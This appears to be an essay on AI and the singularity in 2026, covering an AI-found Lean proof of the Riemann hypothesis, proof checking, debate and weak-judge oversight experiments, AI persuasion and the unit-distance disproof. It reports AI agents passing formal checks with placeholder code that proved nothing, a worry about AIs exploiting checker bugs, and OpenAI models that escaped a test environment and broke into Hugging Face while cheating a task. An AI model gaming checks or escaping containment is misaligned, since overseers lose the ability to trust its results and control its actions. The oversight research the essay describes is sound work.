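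On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. As Maier (2026) explained in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, there was no paper to read. Alpöge released only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. At 40 lines a page, the code would fill 425,000 pages, and someone who read 100 pages a day would need more than eleven years to finish.

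The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly that statement.
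4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled in a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo, and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. A day later it had passed all of Rubinstein's checks, including five hours of checking by six different checkers. The new version is less than half a per cent as long as the original, so the length of a machine's first proof is a poor guide to how long a proof has to be.

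### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. This matters for the singularity because it let mathematicians confirm, within a day of receiving the proof, a hypothesis they had failed to prove for 167 years, without trusting Claude or matching its ability.

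The kernel itself could have a bug. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof, though Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers by different authors, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also created a checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

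In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says that Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The checking did not rely on Claude's work alone. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. An older checker by another author also accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof would have had to get past all of these checkers.

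People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But the code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake would come to light, because Lean would reject any proof. It is more dangerous to include a condition that no number can meet, because the statement is then trivially true and Lean will accept the proof.

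The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal version of this statement sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

Other statements are much harder to judge. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

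In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume the code covers the main theorem.

Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, wants AI systems to put their most consequential claims into a form that machines can check. Park also warns that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Park adds that code can pass as a proof without proving anything, as happened in one attempt to formalise OpenAI's unit-distance result.

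### Experiments with weaker judges

Most questions can't be written in Lean. For these, researchers have tested whether people or weaker AI models can judge answers from an adviser who knows more. The judge usually chooses between two answers. In a debate, two advisers argue, one for each answer. In consultancy, the main alternative, one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can usually ask questions.

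In an early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while they worked on difficult tasks. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people without help.

Later studies gave the advisers a story that the judges could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after hearing from a single human adviser. With AI advisers, there was no clear difference between the two methods, partly because the models of 2023 were bad at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer.

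Debate looked more promising with stronger models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that people were right 88% of the time after AI debates, compared with 60% without help. In tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive led the judges to the truth more often, but making a single adviser more persuasive led them to it less often, because nobody rebuts a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer.

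These judges had an unusual advantage, because the software marked which quotations from the story were genuine. Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine kinds of task, most of which did not involve a hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information but was less capable, debate helped little or not at all. This last result is more relevant to a superintelligence, which would differ from people in ability as well as in information.

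Studies since 2025 have used questions on which people already hold views. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on Covid, to judge claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell slightly with a single AI adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above chance. When small groups voted, with more weight given to confident members, accuracy reached 65.3%.

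| Human judges | Question about | Before or without help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advisers | a hidden story | not given | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI advisers | a hidden story | not given | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | a hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Covid | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
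| Carro and colleagues | science and technology | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

The questions differ too much for the table to show a trend over time. But the best results come from the studies in which judges could rely on verified quotations.

AI judges have done less well. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation. In five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, the strong model solved programming and logic problems while a critic commented on its answers. The critic helped in three pairings, where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tested its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and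 the judge tended to treat its objections as opinions to summarise.

A good critic can turn a hard question into an easy one. Deciding whether a program works on every possible input is difficult, but if the critic names an input on which it fails, the judge can try that input. Cole's audience had the same advantage. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

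Weaker AIs could also supervise stronger ones in stages. Each trusted model would check a somewhat stronger one, which would then become the next checker. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often this would work across a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player wins about ten games in eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7% with debate and less than 14% in three other tests, and the rates fell further as the systems grew stronger.

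Researchers can score these experiments only because they already know the right answers, so they cannot run the same test on questions that only a superintelligence can answer.

### Why being convinced is no test of truth

The Covid study suggests that how convincing an argument is gives only a weak indication of whether it is true. When a single adviser contradicted a judge, judges who were wrong switched to the correct answer 75% of the time, and judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time. If an adviser who contradicts you is equally likely to be right or wrong, these figures imply that when it changes your mind, the chance that it is right rises only from 50% to about 60%.

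Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied persuasion on a much larger scale in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers nearly 19,000 written conversations. AI changed opinions more than champion debaters did, even when the debaters chose their topics and could win £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

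The AI's advantage in persuasion came from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it to human speed and shortened its messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than a coached debater. True and false claims persuaded people about equally well. How strongly listeners suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (a correlation of 0.05).

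A proof checker rejects a false step however fluently the author explains it. These listeners had no such tool. They could in principle have looked up each claim, but 37 claims are too many to look up during a conversation. A superintelligence that wanted to mislead people might be able to do so with many simple claims, without using arguments beyond human understanding.

### From proofs to the purpose of life

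People can check some conclusions much more thoroughly than others. With a formal proof, they only have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Experiments provide the next most thorough check. If a superintelligence says that a new drug halves deaths from some cancer, doctors can give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of patients and compare the deaths in the two halves, without following the reasoning behind the drug. But the trial takes years, and it can't show whether the drug will harm those patients two decades later.

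People can check a forecast only by waiting, and a single forecast is weak evidence about the forecaster. If an AI gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy happen, people have a reason to trust its next forecast of the same kind. Rare disasters happen too seldom to provide such a record. Suppose an AI puts the risk of a catastrophic accident at 1% a year and the true risk is 5%. The chance of twenty years without an accident is 82% at the lower risk and 36% at the higher one, so going that long without an accident would do little to expose the error.

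Policies are even harder to check, because a government sees the results of only the policy it adopts. Suppose an AI advises a country to close its small rural hospitals and buy helicopters. Officials could try this in a few districts and compare death rates. But death rates would not measure how much it matters that villagers would give birth and die far from their families, and the advice depends on that too.

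A claim about values may give people nothing to test. If a superintelligence announced that the purpose of human life is to understand the universe, and that people should give up most other things for it, no observation would prove it wrong. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues for deferring to such a mind anyway. People in earlier centuries confidently defended slavery, and we are probably making moral mistakes that we can't see. A superintelligence's beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so Bostrom thinks we should accept its opinion over our own wherever we can. He used the argument mainly to advise the machine's makers not to build in their present values but to have it work out what they would want if they knew more and thought better.

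Before people defer to another mind, they need to know which one deserves it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts whose reasoning he can't follow. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, the verdicts of people who assess experts, signs of bias, and past success. Past success may be the most useful. For example, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

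If a superintelligence had a superb record in mathematics and medicine, that would be good evidence for its next proof or drug. But its claims about values could not be checked against events, as the prediction of an eclipse can be, so people would have to assume that a mind that was right about those subjects was also right about how to live. Chalmers gave a reason to doubt this when he suggested that the ability to calculate might grow more readily than wisdom.

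Goldman's other kinds of evidence don't solve the problem either. He thought a novice could notice which expert answered the other's objections better, but the AI in the persuasion study would do well on that test whether or not it was right. Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they reach their views independently. Followers who would repeat whatever their guru told them add no evidence, and the same is true of a thousand copies of one model. Different models can catch one another's mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on a test of general knowledge, a model from another family checked answers as well as a much stronger one did. But models that learned from the same human writing could share its moral blind spots.

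Bostrom could reply that people don't have to check each conclusion if they have good reason to think the machine is wise and honest, just as most of us don't check everything a doctor tells us. For values, though, that trust would have to rest almost entirely on how people built and trained the machine, because they could not use its answers to confirm that it was wise and honest. The argument also assumes that questions about values have true answers for a superior mind to find. If the purpose of a life depends partly on what the person living it cares about, more intelligence might not settle it, just as a perfect chess program could not tell a father whether to let his daughter win.

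People could still check parts of what the machine told them. A claim about how to live usually relies on factual claims, such as that people who live that way are more content at eighty, and surveys can test those. People could also wait before acting on what the machine told them. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Waiting a year wouldn't show that a conviction was true, but it would keep someone from giving up a career for an idea that stopped persuading her within that time.

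## Whether checked results become understood

Checking shows that a result is right, but people can build on its ideas only if they also know why it is right. In May 2026, mathematicians took less than two weeks to turn an AI's published proof into a tool for another famous problem. They may need years to understand the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified in a day.

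### The unit-distance problem

Nine dots spaced an inch apart in a straight line form eight pairs that are exactly an inch apart, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing forms 12, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of such pairs grows as the number of dots, n, increases. He later offered $500 for the answer.

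Erdős's best arrangement was also a grid, but with a cleverer choice of distance. On a large grid of whole-number coordinates, a point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 and 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 4² + 3². At distance √65 it has 16, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Shrinking the whole grid turns any of these distances into an inch. Bigger grids have room for distances that occur in more ways, and the number of pairs grows like

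n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with every arrangement. The best ceiling anyone had proved, in 1984, was n^(4/3), which left a wide gap.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model had found arrangements in which the extra part of the exponent stays above a fixed positive number no matter how large n gets.

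### How the construction works

A grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a number at distance √65 from zero. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives all 16 neighbours.

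The model used larger systems of this kind, called number fields. The degree of a field is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify a member. The field of numbers a + bi has degree 2, and the field of numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3 has degree 4. Every member is still a point in the plane.

The mathematician Terence Tao gave a rough calculation that shows why the degree matters, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. Suppose the square of the chosen distance is a product of t primes, each of size about T. In a field of degree D they split, at best, into Dt/2 pairs of factors, which gives

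neighbours of each point ≈ 2^(Dt/2)

number of points n ≈ T^(Dt/2)

so each point has about n^(log 2/log T) neighbours at the right distance. The extra part of the exponent therefore depends only on the size of the primes. Erdős kept the degree at 2, so he could add points only by using more primes, which had to be larger. The model kept its primes fixed and added points by raising the degree.

| Construction | Primes | Degree | Extra part of the exponent |
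|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős, 1946 | more and more | fixed | c/log log n |
| Found with Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | more and more | rising | c/log log log n |
| OpenAI's model, 2026 | fixed | rising | c |

However, numbers in high-degree fields often factor in more than one way, and the resulting losses can cancel the gain. The model limited these losses by using Golod–Shafarevich towers, infinite sequences of ever larger fields that number theorists have known since the 1960s. Researchers had already used such towers to design codes and pack spheres, but not to place dots in a plane.

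### What nine mathematicians did with the proof

On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). It gives a complete proof in a few pages, and someone who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory can follow it.

They also simplified the argument. The model had used many small primes and had to balance how many it could control against how large the losses would grow. Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed that a single prime is enough, and their example uses 101. The paper calls the model's version "unnecessarily subtle". Their example raises the exponent above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Sawin (2026) used the same strategy to get a better figure in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. By July the best known gain was about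 0.036.

The paper also explains why people had missed the idea. Any single number field gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid, so a mathematician who tried a few would see no sign that the choice of field mattered. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree and made no progress. He had thought of letting the degree rise, but found this "very scary". Most people who worked on the problem also believed the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if anyone had asked them to look for one.

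Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to let the degree rise while the primes stay small. He guesses that the list would be fairly short, and that AI may for now have its greatest advantage on problems of this type. If the list is short, this was also an easy case for human understanding, because experts can quickly absorb a proof they could rebuild from a few hints.

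The best evidence that they did absorb it is that they next disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture concerns how many different results come from adding or multiplying any two numbers in a set. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2 give 55 sums and 19 products. According to the conjecture, a large set can't keep both counts much below the square of its size. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built sets that do, also using number fields of rising degree. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) described the work as mostly human and the proof as readable. By 31 May, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Bloom (2026) was explaining the intuition behind both results in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*.

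Thomas Bloom gives only a "moderated yes" on whether people now understand discrete geometry better. They have learned that number theory bears on such problems much more than they suspected. But the counterexample supplied no new geometric tools, whereas a proof that Erdős was right would probably have required some.

### Formal proofs of the same result

Two attempts to formalize the disproof in Lean show how little a program has to understand to satisfy a proof checker. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the task to a team of AI agents. Lean's library lacked most of the number theory the proof needed, and the system's rules forbade the agents to assume it. The agents created a dummy record, labelled it a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code passed every automatic check, although it proved nothing. The agents then got stuck because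 the later geometric steps needed genuine number fields.

The company Logical Intelligence got much further. Its *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes a 33,087-line proof that assumes two theorems from the 1960s, down from about thirty at the start. After the first round, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found errors in how the AI had stated those theorems. Lean could not have caught these errors, and the company had to run the AI again.

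A weaker result needed no such assumptions. Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, used more elementary number theory to refute the original 1946 form of Erdős's conjecture in a one-page argument. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* records that AI systems from three companies formalised the argument in one working day in June.

Formalising a proof usually makes it longer. One of Zhang and colleagues' successful runs, on a different Erdős problem, turned about 62 lines of human prose into 84 lemmas, 14 of them for a step that the human authors called "a routine calculation". Formalising can expose mistakes, and in another paper the agents found and repaired a gap. But a mathematician who understands the argument would rather have the 62 lines, or better still two sentences that let her reconstruct them.

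### The proofs of autumn 2026

The Riemann proof came with the lemmas but no prose. Alpöge first said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge also wrote of the proof, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". His colleagues' 76,000-line version suggests he was right, although it is also code.

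Mathematicians have started trying to understand the proof. Thorne's talk at Cambridge almost overfilled the lecture theatre (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Specialists therefore have familiar places to start, but none of them knows all of that material. Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. For now, Buzzard says, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

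A certified theorem is useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians have published a great many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the "if". But they can't yet take the AI's method and try it on something else, as Bloom and Sawin did with number fields. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so the AI's code doesn't count as one.

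The number of results is a second difficulty. Most of the hundreds that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Quanta magazine. Landymore reports complaints that these proofs too are impractically long and hard to follow. Nine experts read the unit-distance proof before it was made public. Giving 300 results the same attention would take 2,700 readings. Victor Wang, another of the nine, suspects that his colleagues would have been less willing to check details if even that short proof had been a bit longer.

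Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians last summer that the profession should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and simplifying. He thinks the most valuable part of digestion is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". At present, a young mathematician who spends two years making someone else's theorem readable may have little to show a hiring committee.

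### What players learned from AlphaZero and AlphaGo

Chess and Go players have lived with superhuman programs for longer. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that stood for ideas. They kept only those ideas that contained something missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. Then they tested four leading grandmasters on positions that called for those ideas, showed them what AlphaZero would play, and tested them again.

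In one position, AlphaZero retreats its queen to the back row and regroups on the queen's side, although most players would capture with a rook on the king's side. All four grandmasters got better at finding such moves, and their comments suggested they understood the plans.

Four people are too few to show how large the effect is. The study also compared each player only with their own earlier score, so practice may explain some of the gain. The result shows that people can learn some superhuman chess ideas, but not how many, because the researchers had discarded ideas that another AI couldn't learn.

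The evidence from Go covers far more people. In a 2023 study in the journal PNAS, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also became more inventive, with the share of games containing a previously unrecorded strategy rising from 63% in 2015 to 88% in 2018.

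Professionals can copy a program's openings without knowing why they work, so better moves don't prove better understanding. But copying alone would tend to make games more alike, so the new strategies are some evidence that players were working out ideas of their own.

### Chess wins that nobody can explain

Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. They started from all possible checkmates and worked backwards, marking which positions lead to them by force. The resulting table gives the best move in each of more than 400 trillion positions. In some, one side can force a win that takes over 500 moves against the best defence.

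The pieces seem to wander for hundreds of moves in these wins. Experts who play through them find no plan they could describe or reuse. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier discovery, a win in 262 moves, that a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who had learned the game the day before. He compared following the moves to being told the meaning of life and not understanding a word.

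People have been able to learn shorter endings. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that, with a queen against a rook, he could beat a computer defending from such a table within the fifty moves the rules allow. He failed, then studied the ending, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

The 500-move wins are the clearest known case of a result that is certainly correct and that nobody understands. But they are extreme cases, singled out as the longest wins in a table of trillions of positions, whereas mathematicians choose problems partly because they expect illuminating answers. The table may have no pattern to explain, like the long list of genetic variants that affect height. If a future AI found a short principle behind the moves, that would show that the difficulty lay in how the table presents the answer.

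### Whether AI could teach what it finds

Park, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, distinguishes proofs, which are products, from understanding, which is a capacity. Machines can produce proofs and libraries can store them, but only people who have spent years learning how can interpret and challenge them. Park argues that if universities stop training such people, the books will remain but nobody will be able to understand them.

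Park's best example comes from AI research. A few years ago, researchers trained a small neural network to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They found that it had learned on its own to turn addition into rotation around a circle, using a technique called Fourier analysis. They could recognise this only because they already knew Fourier analysis. People who have never learned the relevant mathematics could examine a machine's method and see only numbers.

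Park fears that the United States is losing this capacity just as it becomes more valuable. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its intake by more than half. Both universities made these cuts under budget pressure, and Park doesn't show that AI caused them. Park worries that such cuts will seem reasonable to people who believe machines can do the mathematics.

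AI may become the best teacher of its own results. Tao says that AI tools gave him useful first summaries of the unit-distance arguments and explained the basics of algebraic number theory to him. The Mythos construction in his post reaches a weaker result but needs less background, which is what a good teacher looks for. Zhang and colleagues expect that AI could translate a formal proof back into ordinary language at several levels, from an overview to a full derivation. A student could ask about any line at any hour and get an answer.

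Park answers that mathematics is a skill that people acquire by practice. Even if every operation ever performed were on video, nobody would attempt heart surgery after only watching the videos. This argument works against recorded lectures, but less well against an AI tutor, which can set problems and point out where a student goes wrong. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study improved by working through chess positions, and a machine supplied both the positions and the answers.

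A fluent explanation can also make someone feel she understands when she doesn't. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and the same could be true of explanations. A good test of whether a student understands the unit-distance proof is to ask her to explain, without help, why the same method works less well in three dimensions, where, according to Sawin, the available gain is much smaller.

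The teachers' successes so far have also been with exceptionally well-prepared pupils. Tao is one of the world's leading mathematicians, and the four grandmasters had played chess since childhood. If AI tutors can bring beginners to that level, Park's fear that the skill would be very hard to rebuild becomes less serious. But beginners would still need years of study, and someone would have to pay for that study even though a machine could already produce the proofs.

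## Whether the change comes as a moment or a long transition

If mathematicians need years to absorb one machine's proof, they will cope much better with a singularity that takes decades than with one that takes a summer. Vinge's 1993 essay describes a fast one, in which researchers adjust a few settings on a machine that has never shown any sign of intelligence and are surprised when it becomes intelligent. Vinge wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, we would be in the posthuman era.

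### Hard and soft takeoffs

Vinge took slower versions seriously too. In the 1998 email debate that Finney took part in, he divided the possible futures into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity. He counted a singularity as none at all if nobody could recognise it. In the gentlest version he considered, people and their machines gradually grow into a single superhuman organism. He recalled that someone at a 1982 AI conference thought this had already happened centuries ago.

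The best-known account of a gradual change is Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), in which he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He expected each new ability to become routine soon after it arrived. He described progress as a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical to anyone looking ahead and flat to anyone looking back.

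An exponential curve has the same shape from every point on it, so people living through exponential growth have no reason to call their own year the turning point. In an intelligence explosion, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the percentage growth rate rises every year.

Calling the change "gentle" suggests that it will be benign as well as slow, but a slow change can still do harm, even if it gives people more time to prepare. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to reassure people when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

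In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At a more usual 3%, output takes about 23 years to double. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has had.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

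On 25 July 2026, Altman told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) argues that he was wrong. It recounts that, days before his remark, two OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Musk agreed with Altman. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Musk had been saying the same since January, and that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, placed us "in the foothills of the singularity".

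In an interview released by another podcast on 6 December, Altman said that we are "on the eve of the singularity" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). That places the singularity in the future, which doesn't fit what he said in July. It fits even less well with his 2025 essay, where he described us as "past the event horizon".

| Speaker | Date | Where we are | What the speaker points to |
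|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | June 2025 | past the event horizon | the takeoff has started, though life still feels normal |
| Musk | since January 2026 | in the singularity | AI is superhuman at many things |
| Altman | July 2026 | in the singularity | superintelligence no longer seems a distant dream |
| Hassabis | 2026 | in the foothills | the climb has begun and the peak is ahead |
| Altman | December 2026 | on the eve | the next models will invent things that nobody could before |

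The December interview blurs the distinction that might reconcile Altman's statements, between what AI can do (July) and what it will do to the world (December). In an edited Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), Altman also says that the strangest part of living through the singularity so far is how odd time feels. He seems to use "singularity" loosely, for a period with no definite start, so a change in his wording is poor evidence that anything has happened.

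Musk's test is too easy to pass. Computers were superhuman at arithmetic, storing records and chess before 2000, so he would have to say which other tasks count, and how many.

Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, set a stricter test. He said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that in a singularity AI would set its own goals, be able to sustain itself, and escape control. By contrast, the models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

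In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) looks for a feedback loop in which AI produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. His evidence comes mostly from November 2026. He stresses that Claude improved an old partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August, and that a full proof followed three months later. This shows how fast AI is improving at mathematics, but a theorem about prime numbers doesn't obviously help anyone build a better model.

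A more relevant example is OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of an AI model's computing. But earlier record-breaking methods saved time only on matrices far larger than any used in practice. A loose version of the loop is also decades old. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He expected this to produce exponential progress but saw no reason for it to become explosive.

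### Fast in laboratories, slow in daily life

Finney suggested in 1998 that new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would then rush ahead while others hung back, an effect he called "social shear". Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice.

Hanson's point explains why the public might hardly notice an explosion. Suppose that laboratories produce 100 useful inventions a year and people adopt 50 of them. If research becomes ten times as fast but adoption rises by only a fifth, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, laboratories will produce 1,000 inventions a year and people will adopt 60. Outside the laboratories, people will see life change only slightly faster than before.

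But the stock of unused inventions now grows by 940 a year instead of 50. If AI later removed whatever was slowing adoption, many of these inventions could reach the public at once. Daily life might then change suddenly, years after the breakthroughs that made the change possible.

The same delay occurs in medicine. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a new trial a lung drug it had created with generative AI. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. Altman said in the December interview that he had no strong intuition about how much such experiments would slow progress, and that experts had given him very different predictions.

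People may also miss the moment because they change along with the world. Michael Lorrey, who joined Finney in the 1998 debate, thought people would always see the singularity ahead of them and never reach it. As they became more capable, they would see further, and they would still think of themselves as ordinary humans. He wrote that some people already found the internet culture of 1998 incomprehensible.

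Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might accept the change calmly, with the singularity always seeming to lie ahead. But he compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. The growth is gradual, with no particular day on which the embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to call the child an enhanced embryo. A transition can therefore be gradual throughout and still produce something different in kind.

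Historians have named such transitions long afterwards. The term "industrial revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s, about a century after James Watt's steam engines went on sale, and historians still disagree about when the revolution began.

### How one might date a singularity

Future historians would need markers that they could check without first agreeing on what a singularity is. Five candidates give different answers for December 2026:

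| Marker | Met? |
|---|---|
| AI research continues without people | no |
| World output doubles within four years | no |
| Experts cannot follow important new results | for now, in parts of mathematics |
| Experts cannot foresee what AI will do within a year | largely, in mathematics |
| AI surpasses people at every intellectual task | no |

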